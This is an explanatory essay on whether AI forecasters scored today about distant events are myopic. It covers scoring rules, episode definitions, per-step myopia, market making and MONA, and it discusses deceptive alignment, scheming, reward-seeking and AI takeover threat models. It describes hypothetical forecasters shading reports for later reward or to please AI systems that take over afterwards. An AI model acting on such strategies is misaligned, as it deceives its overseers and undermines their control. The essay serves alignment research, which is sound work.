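# Is a forecaster myopic if it is scored today on predictions about the distant future?

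## What does it mean to score a forecast about the distant future today?

In AI safety research, a *myopic* system is, roughly, one that does not sacrifice performance now for later gains. Researchers borrowed the medical term for short-sightedness because short-sighted systems looked safer than far-sighted ones, but they have not settled on a single definition. Some use the word for a system that ignores any reward beyond its current task. Others mean a system that does not represent the future at all, or one that disregards the effects of its own outputs. These definitions agree for a program that labels photographs but differ for a forecaster, because a forecaster can be scored within seconds on a prediction about an event decades away, and may have to reason about those decades to predict well.

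Suppose someone asks a language model, a system trained to produce text, in December 2026 for the probability that people will be living on Mars on 1 January 2060. We'll call this model the 2060 forecaster. Shorter-range questions of this kind are routine. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the September 2025 round of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by AI systems, included "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"

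### Scoring a probability

The usual rule is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the 2060 forecaster reports 0.7 and people are living on Mars on the day, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If nobody is, its score is 0.49. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to report the probability it believes. If that probability is p, its expected loss from reporting f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on f, and it is zero when f = p. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 has one of 0.25. Statisticians call a rule a *proper scoring rule* if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report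 does not affect the outcome. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give an example of a simpler rule that lacks this property, a linear rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 0.7 then expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so the rule pushes reports to 0% or 100%.

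Properness holds only on average, so a single outcome can mislead. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses the example of a die roll. The right probability for a six is 1/6, yet when a six comes up, that forecast loses 0.69 and a forecast of 1 loses nothing. Only a large batch of questions shows whether a forecaster's 0.7 is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of such events fail to happen (the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes calibration in these terms). So even in 2060, the Mars question alone would reveal little about the forecaster.

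### Four scoring set-ups

The Brier rule scores a forecast against an outcome, and the Mars question has none yet. Developers can wait for the outcome or score the forecast against a substitute.

| Set-up | Standard of comparison | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Past-question scoring | The recorded answer to an older long-range question, such as one posed as of 1990 about 2020 | At once |
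| Judge scoring | What a person, a panel or another model thinks of the forecast now | As soon as the judge has read it |
| Later-forecast scoring | A later forecast or market price | Days to perhaps a year later, long before 2060 |
| Resolution scoring | The event itself | 2060 |

An *immediately scored forecaster* is one whose score is fixed when it answers or soon after, whatever date the question concerns. Forecasters scored by the past-question, judge and later-forecast methods all meet this definition, though later-forecast scoring requires a slightly looser reading of "soon". Resolution scoring is delayed until the question resolves.

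Much of the recent training work uses **past-question scoring**. One training question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model sees only news published up to 15 January. A separate, fixed program reads the later news and records yes or no, without access to the forecast or its reasoning. Because training happens after the event, the answer is already known and the forecast can be scored immediately. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a larger effort that trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 samples, plus 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

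Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, distinguish the question date, which limits what the forecaster may know, from the resolution date, when the outcome is settled. For the tariff question, the two are at most 45 days apart. Testing a thirty-year forecast on past events is harder, because an ordinary language model's training data already includes what happened in 2020. The test requires a model whose training data ends decades ago, and several now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also covers ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 could answer a question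 about 1960 and be scored the same day. The developer can't score the 2060 answer itself this way, but scores the model on other questions and trusts the skill to carry over.

Recent examples of **judge scoring** for forecasts are scarcer. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, mentions Echo, a system whose developers describe training with "process-based rewards" on unresolved events. Since the outcomes aren't known yet, these rewards have to depend on some assessment of how the model made its forecast. A clearer example would be a panel of economists marking the 2060 forecaster's reasoning out of ten. Properness doesn't ensure honesty here, because the best report is whichever one the judge will rate highest. That is the honest probability only if the judge's marks happen to favour honesty.

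A mechanical check can replace the judge. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes 1,000 generated questions that resolve by or in 2028, and tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other without waiting for the events. Levy notes that a forecaster can game such tests by answering 0.5 to both a question and its negation, which is consistent but uninformative.

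The original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used **later-forecast scoring** for questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and from similar forecasting sites. Until a question resolved, each forecast was scored by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. After that, it was scored against the true outcome. The current leaderboard instead computes market scores on resolved questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). *Save 2050* (2026) proposes something similar to the original design for very long horizons, modeled on futures exchanges, where traders settle gains and losses daily instead of waiting for delivery. If the 2060 forecaster reported 0.30 today and the consensus a year from now were 0.35, its penalty would be 0.0025. It minimizes its expected penalty by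 reporting the average value it expects the later consensus to take, which equals the probability of the event only if the later consensus will be right on average.

In one of Levy's experiments, there was no delay between forecast and score. Levy trained small language models to match the current prices of 512 heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the market Polymarket. Levy used prices because single outcomes are noisy. A good market price for one face of a die would stay near 1/6, while the outcome of a roll is recorded as 0 or 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this comparison measured agreement with another forecast, not with the eventual outcomes.

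The clearest recent example of **resolution scoring** is *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment in which an agent searches for evidence on open questions and gives a probability. Once the event resolves, the agent's reward is minus the squared error, or −1, the worst possible score, if it failed to give a valid probability. This is practical when questions resolve soon. On the Mars question, the reward would arrive after thirty-three years, when probably nobody would still be training that model.

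### Reward, step, episode and discount rate

FutureWorld and most of the other training projects above use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a numerical score, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Arguments about myopia use four terms from this field, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook.

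A *step* is one round of interaction: the system receives some information, acts, and gets a *reward*, which is a single number. Under the Brier rule the reward is the loss with a minus sign, so −0.09 in the example above. An *episode* is a run of steps with a definite end, such as one game of chess, and the next episode starts afresh however the last one finished. The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count towards the total that the system learns to maximize:

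R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 0.39 of its face value. With γ = 0, only R₁ counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". (Economists use "discount rate" the other way round, with a high rate meaning impatience.)

The designer largely chooses where a step or an episode begins and ends. A language model writes its forecast as a long string of word fragments, perhaps with web searches in between, and a designer may treat each fragment, each search or the finished forecast as a step. Episodes also vary. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), each episode is a single prediction. The training method in *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates, rewards each forecast and maximizes the sum of the rewards. If the 2060 forecaster revised its answer every January, a designer could treat the revisions as thirty-odd separate episodes or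 as one long episode.

### The training signal and the trained system

A score affects a model during training. In the method Levy used, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training then strengthens whatever produced the better-than-average ones. Suppose the answers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happened. The squared-error losses are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30, so training nudges the model towards the kind of reasoning that led to 0.6 and 0.8. This leaves the model with changed parameters, which may or may not encode anything about scores.

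"Myopic" can describe a training signal or a trained system. A training signal is myopic if the reward for an answer depends only on that answer. A trained system is myopic if it chooses its outputs in a short-sighted way, in whatever sense of "short-sighted" is intended. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions, calls these myopic training and myopic cognition, and argues that the first might produce the second but is not sufficient for it. The essay also distinguishes "reward", the number a system receives in training, from "utility", whatever the system is internally trying to maximize. The reward measures how well the system did but is weak evidence of its utility, just as a teacher who marks an exam learns little about whether the pupil was working for the mark or for a career.

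### Why safety researchers wanted myopia

In machine learning, "myopic" began as a plain technical description. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, by Knox and Stone, uses "myopic agent" for one that heavily discounts future reward, and as its title makes clear, they hoped to move away from myopia. Safety researchers came to see myopia as desirable. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave an early description of a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question put to it and ignores long-term consequences.

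Hubinger was concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well in training because doing so helps it reach some other goal later, and then pursues that goal once training is over. This strategy makes sense only if the system can gain by cooperating now and defecting afterwards. A system that never gives up present reward for later reward seems to have no such motive. Hubinger did not think that myopia alone would make a system safe, but expected it at least to prevent deceptive alignment.

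*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the idea with a button that earns an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it, while one that adds the two together doesn't, because pressing totals −9 and not pressing totals 0. The second agent accepts less now to have more later, which deception also requires. It is disputed whether a myopic agent would press every time, but myopia is appealing because it could let researchers rule out a whole family of schemes without anticipating each one.

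A system has a reason to resist shutdown because it cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, and some hope that myopia would weaken that reason. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines myopic goals as ones that concern the state of the world at most one time step ahead, and says that they often leave a system open to correction but reduce its performance. This definition limits which states of the world matter to the agent, whereas the button tests which rewards count.

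### Three horizons

A forecaster seems likely to be myopic because its task ends once it has answered one question and been scored, but "short-sighted" can refer to any of three distances in time.

The first time span is the delay before the score arrives. For the 2060 forecaster, this ranges from seconds with an automated judge to thirty-three years under resolution scoring. The second is the time until the date the forecast concerns, which the question fixes at 2060 however the forecast is scored. The third is the horizon of influence, which is how far in the future an effect can be and still make a difference to which answer the system gives.

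A forecaster's horizon of influence can be shorter or longer than the time until the event it predicts. Suppose the 2060 forecaster works through three decades of rocket development and reports the probability it arrives at, and the report's possible effects play no part in its choice. Its subject is distant, its score may be immediate, and its horizon of influence is zero. Now suppose a system predicts whether it will rain within the hour and is scored within the hour, but exaggerates the chance of a storm because alarmed users will consult it more next month. An effect a month away shapes its answer, even though the subject and the score are both near. Hubinger's worry about deception concerns the horizon of influence, which a developer cannot determine from the scoring schedule or the date in the question.

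## Is the forecaster myopic if the episode ends when the score arrives?

On the simplest definition, a system is myopic if it doesn't give up reward in the current episode for reward in later ones. This is *episode-level myopia*. It doesn't limit how far ahead the system thinks, so a forecaster can reason at length about the rocket industry of the 2050s and still be myopic. The 2060 forecaster can easily meet this definition if its episode ends today, when the score arrives. But if the episode runs for years, a forecaster can also meet it while accepting a loss today for a gain in 2050.

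### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose the forecaster answers one question a day. On Monday it answers the Mars question, and the developer scores the forecast against that evening's market price, which the forecaster expects to be 0.30 on average. The developer then publishes the forecast. Tuesday's question is whether a rocket company's shares will close higher that day. If the published forecast was 0.30, the shares are as likely to rise as to fall, so the best answer is 0.5, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If it was 0.40, the news encourages investors and the shares have a 70% chance of rising, so the best answer is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.40 instead of 0.30 on Monday therefore raises Monday's expected loss by (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01 and lowers Tuesday's by 0.04.

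If each day is its own episode, an episode-myopic forecaster reports 0.30. It may know exactly how reporting 0.40 would affect the share price, but it ignores Tuesday's gain of 0.04 when choosing Monday's report. If the developer adds the two losses together and gives one reward for the total, the same forecaster reports 0.40, because that lowers the total loss by 0.03. It is still episode-myopic, since it has given up nothing for the sake of a later episode. If the developer instead discounts Tuesday's reward, shading the report raises the discounted total reward whenever γ × 0.04 is more than 0.01, that is, when γ is above 0.25.

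The definition rules out sacrifices but doesn't restrict how a forecaster breaks ties. If a judge gives whole-number scores and both 0.30 and 0.31 earn eight out of ten, a forecaster could choose 0.31 because it would help on Tuesday and still be episode-myopic.

*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a stranger exception based on *superrationality*, in which an agent assumes that others who reason exactly as it does will make the same choice. Suppose every day's forecast affects the next day's question in the way Monday's did. Tuesday's forecaster, not knowing what Monday's forecaster reported, may reason that if it shades, Monday's forecaster shaded too and left it an easier question. Shading is then associated with a loss 0.03 lower than honesty, and the whole difference falls within Tuesday's own score, so the forecaster shades without sacrificing today's score for a later one. The essay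 concludes that such an agent has a non-myopic decision theory, even though it cares only about the present.

### Where an episode ends

A developer can call Monday and Tuesday separate episodes, but the label alone doesn't make them separate in training. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training might produce systems that perform well in order to gain power later. His section *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the word.

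The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a conversation with a user, that the designer rewards at its end and decides to call an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time whose consequences training directly pressures the model to optimize. Training doesn't penalize a model for ignoring what its actions cause after that span. Carlsmith ties this to gradients, the small adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters. A consequence falls within the incentivized episode if it can happen before an adjustment and affect it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no adjustment could respond to anything later. The same limit applies to a six-month training run for the 2060 forecaster, whatever year its questions concern.

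Carlsmith tests whether an intuitive episode is also an incentivized one by imagining an agent that can either take 1 unit of reward each day or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent towards passing the reward on, a day is not an incentivized episode. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which the result depended on the training algorithm.

Training need not favour shading on Monday, even though the model does better overall when it shades. The method from the previous section compares several answers to the same question. On Monday the model writes several forecasts, and the 0.40 scores worse on average than the 0.30, so training weakens whatever produced it. On Tuesday the easier question raises the score of every answer equally, and so raises the average by the same amount. The benefit cancels out when training compares the answers, so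 Monday's forecast gets no credit for making Tuesday's question easier.

Selection among trained copies of the forecaster can still favor one that accepts a worse score on one day to get a better score later. Carlsmith describes a developer who has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice an earlier game to win the last would have an advantage. Likewise, if a developer trained 1,000 copies of the forecaster for 100 days and kept the copy with the best score on the final day, a copy that distorted its forecast on day 99 to raise its score on day 100 would have an edge, even if no daily update had depended on the next day's score. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradients.

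Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, not as a span of time. An episode need not match a transcript. If a model does a task and then, in a separately rewarded part of the transcript, confesses to having cheated, the work and the confession are separate episodes. Several transcripts that contribute to one reward can also form a single episode. So if the 2060 forecaster gives a probability and then earns a separate reward for criticizing its own reasoning, the conversation contains two episodes. If fifty copies each give a probability and the developer scores only the average, all fifty are in the same episode.

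### The four set-ups

Past-question scoring gives the episode its clearest boundary. The answer is already recorded and nothing the forecast causes can affect the update, so the incentivized episode can end within seconds. Mallen's definition gives the same boundary if each forecast has its own reward. A forecaster trained this way can answer the Mars question as another self-contained task and be episode-myopic.

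The isolation that makes the boundary clear also makes the forecaster's motives harder to test. Past questions give the forecaster no chance to distort Monday's answer to improve Tuesday's score, so a patient forecaster and a myopic one can earn identical scores. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, another section of the report, Carlsmith suggests that a goal extending past the episode may develop when training offers few opportunities to trade reward now for reward later. The remedy is to create such opportunities and train the model not to take them. Carlsmith expects this to work better before the model understands that it is in training, because a patient model that does understand may refuse the trade to protect its goal.

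Under judge scoring, the episode ends once the judge has given a mark and training has used it. Under later-forecast scoring, it lasts until someone records the later price, so a one-year wait makes a one-year episode. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) describes a way to divide a long question into shorter episodes. For a November election, the developer asks a model in August to predict its September answer, in September to predict its October answer, and in October to predict the result. The developer scores each prediction against the next one, and only the last against the result, so the reward for the August prediction arrives in September. The Mars question would need about thirty-three of these episodes if each lasted a year.

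Under resolution scoring, the incentivized episode could last until 2060 if someone still has the model then and updates it. A forecaster that wants only the reward for this episode would still fit the definition of myopia, but for thirty-three years it would have a reason to care what happened to Mars exploration and to the people scoring it. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system that seeks reward only within a month-long episode has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process, if the attempt would bring it more reward within the month.

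Under Mallen's definition, by contrast, if the forecaster in the resolution case answers once and no other action shares the reward, the episode is that single answer, however long the reward takes to arrive. The long delay gives the forecaster a stake in distant events, but having only one action limits what it can do about them. Mallen expects a takeover to require many actions within an episode, or else cooperation between episodes. A forecaster that revised its answer every year and received one reward at the end would have both a stake in distant events and decades of opportunities to influence them.

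Being myopic at the episode level is therefore separate from having a short horizon in calendar time. The forecaster scored at resolution could meet the episode-level definition with a horizon of thirty-three years. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) also allows for a system that seeks reward beyond its current episode but is myopic in calendar time. For example, a forecaster that answered 10,000 questions in an hour, each as its own episode, might lose points on the first to make the rest easier, and still care about nothing after that hour. It would fail the episode-level definition.

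### When the judge looks ahead

Although judge scoring uses a short episode, the judge can still reward an answer for what it will lead to later. Carlsmith describes a developer who wants a system to maximize a company's long-term profit. Waiting a year after the system acts and then rewarding it according to the accounts would take too long to repeat many times, so the developer immediately rewards each action that seems likely to raise long-term profit.

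If the developer judges well enough, the highest-scoring policy may be to actually pursue long-term profit, though the system might instead learn to pursue the developer's approval. Carlsmith compares this to working for a supervisor who is hard to fool, where an employee may get the best reviews by thinking about profit and not about the supervisor at all. Carlsmith grants that it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the system towards the long-term goal, since that goal earns more reward. He still calls the goal "beyond episode" because the profit itself arrives too late to affect the update.

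Carlsmith's two descriptions of the incentivized episode give different answers in this case. Under the first, the episode extends to every consequence that training penalizes a model for ignoring, so it includes next year's profit, because the developer marks down actions that neglect it. Under the second, the episode includes only consequences that can happen and then affect the update, so it ends when the developer gives the reward. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who perfectly predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually bring in. The supervisor would immediately make the same updates as someone who waited and counted the coins. Carlsmith concedes that one could then plausibly extend the episode to the moment the coins arrive, but keeps to the second, causal definition.

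The causal definition seems right for locating the end of an episode. Today's score stays the same even if the judge's prediction turns out to be wrong, and a system can earn it by persuading the judge. But the definition is much less informative about the goal that training produces. Identical updates to the same model produce the same trained system, and if that system's goal is profit ten years from now, it isn't myopic just because its reward arrived within a minute. As Carlsmith notes, the evaluator's judgement, rather than the length of the episode, is the main limit on how far ahead the model thinks in this kind of training.

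### A forecast about 2060 and a goal for 2060

Suppose a panel with excellent judgement about long-range forecasts marks the 2060 forecaster. As in the profit case, today's reward depends on someone's view of a distant year, but the panel marks an answer by whether it is right, whereas the developer marks an action by what it will bring about. If the panel thinks the chance of people living on Mars is 0.30, a forecaster that answers 0.30 gets full marks whether it wants a settlement, wants to prevent one or has no preference. Training therefore pushes the forecaster to model 2060 well, but not to want anything in particular to be true in 2060.

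Suppose a panel of Mars enthusiasts scores each forecast by how much it will help bring about a settlement, perhaps by attracting investors. A report of 0.60 might then score higher than 0.30, and if the panel were good enough at recognizing what helps, the best policy might be to pursue a settlement. This is like the profit case, except that the goal is a settlement instead of money. Both panels ask about the same date and give their scores equally quickly, so the length of the episode can't distinguish them.

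The first panel's forecaster could have a within-episode goal even while it reasons about 2060. As Carlsmith uses the term, such a goal need not be defined in terms of an episode or a unit of time. For example, a model might care whether its answer is honest but not about what the answer leads to. A forecaster that cares whether its forecast turns out to be correct, however, cares what happens in 2060. The panel might give both forecasters the same marks. Carlsmith suspects that predictions of consequences are noisier than the consequences themselves, and therefore less useful for distinguishing between the long-term goals that training might instil.

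Training can penalize a long-term goal if it interferes with the task. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. That model would score badly, and so would a forecaster that used its answer to campaign for better data on Mars missions. But a forecaster that reported 0.30 and waited for a later opportunity would lose no points.

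### When the score may not be final

In the cases so far, each score was final, but developers keep records and can rescore old answers. The question in the title of Mallen's February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, therefore applies directly to a forecaster whose answers are kept on file.

Suppose a judge marks the Mars forecast today, then revises the mark in 2028 and 2030 as evidence comes in, and the developer updates the model each time. The incentivized episode lasts until 2030, even though the first reward arrives within minutes and the developer may still call each question an episode. A forecaster might give an unpopular answer and accept four out of ten today because it expects nine in 2030. Both marks are for the same answer, so the forecaster would not be sacrificing one episode for another, even though it would look patient.

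The episode's boundary is harder to find if the forecaster expects rescoring that nobody has planned. Rescoring that never happens can't affect an update, so the incentivized episode still ends today. But the forecaster acts on its own expectations, which depend partly on which reward it cares about. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that aims to do well under the reward process used at one particular time from a model that aims to do well under whatever process people actually use to evaluate it. A forecaster of the first kind that cares about the 2026 rules has no reason to think about an examiner in 2060, but one of the second kind has a reason to predict that examiner's preferences and perhaps to influence them. Carlsmith guesses that the second kind is more likely, because once the rules change, further training penalizes a model that still follows the old ones.

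The future examiner could be an AI instead of the developer. Mallen speculates that systems with long calendar horizons might expect future AIs to take over and reward them retroactively for having helped, and classes such systems with schemers because they might behave in the same way. *Recursive forecasting* raises a similar worry that a forecaster asked about an AI takeover might give the answer it expects the AIs in control afterwards to reward, instead of the one it believes. The episode-level definition could still count this forecaster as myopic, since it might want only the reward for its current answer, but the forecaster could never be sure that the episode had ended.

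Immediate scoring provides some resistance, because the forecaster loses reward whenever the answer for the imagined examiner differs from the one that scores best today, and training may remove the habit. *Recursive forecasting* acknowledges this but adds that training may be too lax for it to matter. A horizon limited in calendar time would address the problem more directly. A forecaster that cared only about reward in the next month would disregard a reward given in 2060, even one for today's answer.

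## Does judging each step separately change the verdict?

If the 2060 forecaster gives one answer and receives one score, judging it by the step or by the episode gives the same verdict. If it gives several reports, the verdicts can differ, and a forecaster that is myopic at the episode level may misreport its beliefs partway through.

*Per-step myopia* means choosing each output only for the reward credited to that output. It amounts to a discount factor of zero. Like episode-level myopia, it limits which rewards count, but not the forecaster's reasoning or its memory of earlier reports.

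### Which decisions care about which rewards

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, describes many kinds of myopia with one function, fₙ(i), which is the weight that a system's nth decision puts on its ith reward. In per-step myopia, which Demski calls *absolute myopia*, fₙ(i) is 1 if i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. A forecaster that maximizes its total reward within each episode instead has fₙ(i) = 1 for every reward in the same episode as decision n, and 0 for the rest.

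Demski also uses "myopic" in a wider sense, for any objective whose weights cannot be written as a function of i alone, which means that the weight of at least one reward varies between decisions. Absolute myopia fits this definition because reward 2 has a weight of 0 in decision 1 and a weight of 1 in decision 2. Daily episodes fit it too, because Tuesday's reward counts in Tuesday's decision but not in Monday's.

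Ordinary discounting is not myopic in Demski's wider sense. With γ = 0.5, decision n gives a future reward i the weight 0.5^(i−n). Multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same number changes none of its choices, and multiplying these by 0.5^n leaves 0.5^i, which doesn't depend on n. Redwood Research notes that a system that discounts this way would, at each step, let the next step take control. The same holds for γ = 0.01, although a forecaster with that discount rate would give tomorrow very little weight and would report an honest 0.30 in the Monday and Tuesday example. At γ = 0 the rescaling no longer works, and the objective becomes myopic. Demski's wider sense therefore concerns whether a system's decisions agree with each other, not how far ahead it looks.

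### One answer for one score

When a forecaster makes one decision and receives one reward, there is only one weight to set. A forecaster whose only objective is its own score is therefore both per-step myopic and episode-myopic in all four scoring set-ups, even if it isn't scored until 2060. A discount rate of zero removes the rewards for later steps, but a late reward for the current step still counts in full, so the forecaster scored at resolution still has a stake in what happens with Mars over the next thirty-three years.

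The two verdicts match only if the whole answer counts as a single step. Suppose a developer counts each word fragment as a step, gives one score at the end and sets γ to 0. Training would then reward only the last fragment and do nothing to improve the reasoning before it, though a language model may still prepare for fragments it has yet to write. A developer who wants per-step myopia has to treat the answer as one step or score the reasoning separately.

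### Two reports on one question

Suppose a developer asks the forecaster for the probability, as of 1990, of an event in 2020, then shows it news up to 2005 and asks again. The developer scores the first report by its squared distance from the second, and the second by its squared distance from the outcome. Because the outcome is already on record, the whole exercise takes seconds. The forecaster initially gives the event a probability of 0.7, and expects the news to move that to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance.

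The forecaster's best first report is 0.7, the average of what it expects to report later. If the news then raises its belief to 0.9, a per-step forecaster reports 0.9, because that gives the second report its best expected score. The first report's loss is then (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04. A forecaster that minimizes total loss over the episode also counts the first report's loss, so it picks the second report, b, that minimizes (b − 0.7)² + (b − 0.9)², which is 0.8, halfway between the two.

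| Forecaster | Second report | Loss on the first report | Extra loss on the second report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Episode total | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The table leaves out the expected loss of 0.09 that any forecaster with a belief of 0.9 faces when the outcome comes in. If the news is bad, the per-step forecaster reports 0.5 and the other reports 0.6, and the losses are the same.

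The second forecaster is episode-myopic, since both scores belong to the current episode. But it moves its reports only part of the way toward its new belief, so someone relying on its second report sees 0.8 when the forecaster believes 0.9. The gap grows with more reports. Suppose the developer scores each report against the next and only the last against the outcome, and that nine reports remain when the good news arrives. If no more news follows, the forecaster minimizes its total score by moving 0.02 at a time, reporting 0.72, then 0.74, and reaching only 0.88 in its last report.

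Setting γ to 0 doesn't necessarily prevent this. The first report's score arrives only after the forecaster makes its second report. If the training program credits each report with whatever reward comes next, the second report receives both scores, and training still favours 0.8. The developer has to credit each score to the report it evaluates. Scoring both reports against the outcome would also remove the incentive, because neither report would then affect the other's score.

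### A market in arguments

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes a training method that relies on per-step myopia. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will finally think about a question. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible. The predictor makes a new estimate that takes the argument into account, and the rounds continue until its estimates settle. The developer then discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, whose estimate should now allow for every argument the adversary could have found.

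The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose "yes" shares cost $0.40 and a trader can act to raise the probability of the event to 0.60. A dollar buys 2.5 shares, which are worth $1.50 on average after the trader acts. The trader profits most by moving the probability as far as possible from the current price, so if the price doesn't move while such traders are active, it must already reflect everything they could do. In Hubinger's method, the event is what the person will think, and arguments are the actions that change it.

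If the question were about Mars, the predictor would get its score as soon as the person had heard the arguments. It would be estimating an informed person's opinion, which could differ from the true probability if the most persuasive arguments were false.

Both models have to be myopic from one round to the next. A patient adversary might hold information back and release it slowly to earn more. Suppose that early in training, before the predictor has learned to expect rebuttals, a decisive argument would move its estimate from 0.30 to 0.60 and leave nothing more to say. A per-step adversary uses that argument at once and earns 0.30. A patient one first presents a weak argument that moves the estimate to 0.50, then a rebuttal that brings it back to 0.30, and only then the decisive argument, for a total of 0.70. A patient predictor could cause trouble too, because each estimate affects which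 argument the adversary chooses next.

Katja Grace had earlier suggested something similar, paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that it wouldn't work, because a liar who planned ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger considers the need for per-step myopia an advantage. He argues that nearly every training method needs some kind of myopia and that this kind should be easier to verify. In AI safety via debate, where two models argue before a judge, a debater has to plan across the turns of one debate but must not care about the next. An inspector would therefore find multi-step planning in any debater and would have to determine whether it stops at the end of the debate. In market making, the inspector only has to determine whether a model plans across rounds at all. Hubinger expects detecting such planning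 to be considerably easier than measuring how far it extends. Under the proposal, a person would inspect the model with the predictor's help, and training would penalize any model that seems non-myopic.

Hubinger's argument is plausible for the adversary, but a model that forecasts Mars settlement would be harder to inspect. To forecast well, the model has to represent engineers and governments who make plans over decades. An inspector would find multi-step planning inside the model and would then have to work out whether the plans were the model's own or those of the people it represents.

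### Caring about the return on one action

Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Redwood Research describes a *return-on-the-action seeker*, a system that at each step cares only about the return on its current action. If the discount factor γ is 0, that return is just the immediate reward r_t, and the system is per-step myopic. If γ is higher, the system also considers later rewards, but only because they count toward the current action's return.

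With a single reward at the end, a system that seeks the return on each step separately behaves just like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. Suppose the forecaster searches for evidence, reads it, writes notes and answers, and then receives a reward of −0.09. With γ = 1, the return on each of the four steps is −0.09, which is also the reward for the episode. At every step, the forecaster maximizes its return by making the final answer as good as possible. Developers usually train language models with a single final reward, so they can't tell from good performance in training which of the two systems they have produced.

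The action-seeker and the episode-seeker behave differently when steps have separate rewards. In the two-report example, if the developer credits each score to its own report, the action-seeker reports 0.9 and the episode-seeker 0.8. Training can also make them behave differently by accident. Some common algorithms limit how much one update can change each action, and Redwood Research thinks this can leave different actions in an episode with slightly different incentives.

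The difference could matter for safety. A takeover would probably need many actions, and an AI that chose each one only for that action's own return would face a problem like Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only in return for payment later, but the traveller has no reason to pay once safely in town. Once the AI controlled the reward, rewarding the earlier actions that had helped would not increase the return on its current action. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because rewarding them would by then require almost no sacrifice, so even a slight concern for the return on earlier actions might be enough.

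### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A forecaster that takes several steps may need its early steps to prepare for later ones, but a discount rate of zero removes the usual way of teaching this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training considers each step alone and maximizes the sum of an immediate reward and an approval reward. The approval reward is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the system's future prospects, which the overseer must make without observing what the action led to.

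Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" in a blog post about the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead gets foresight from optimization. It credits an action with the rewards that actually follow it, so it can discover plans that no human understands. A system trained with MONA has an incentive to use only long-term plans whose steps look good to the overseer. The system can therefore be myopic at each step and still take actions whose benefits come long afterward, much like a forecaster whose judge looks ahead.

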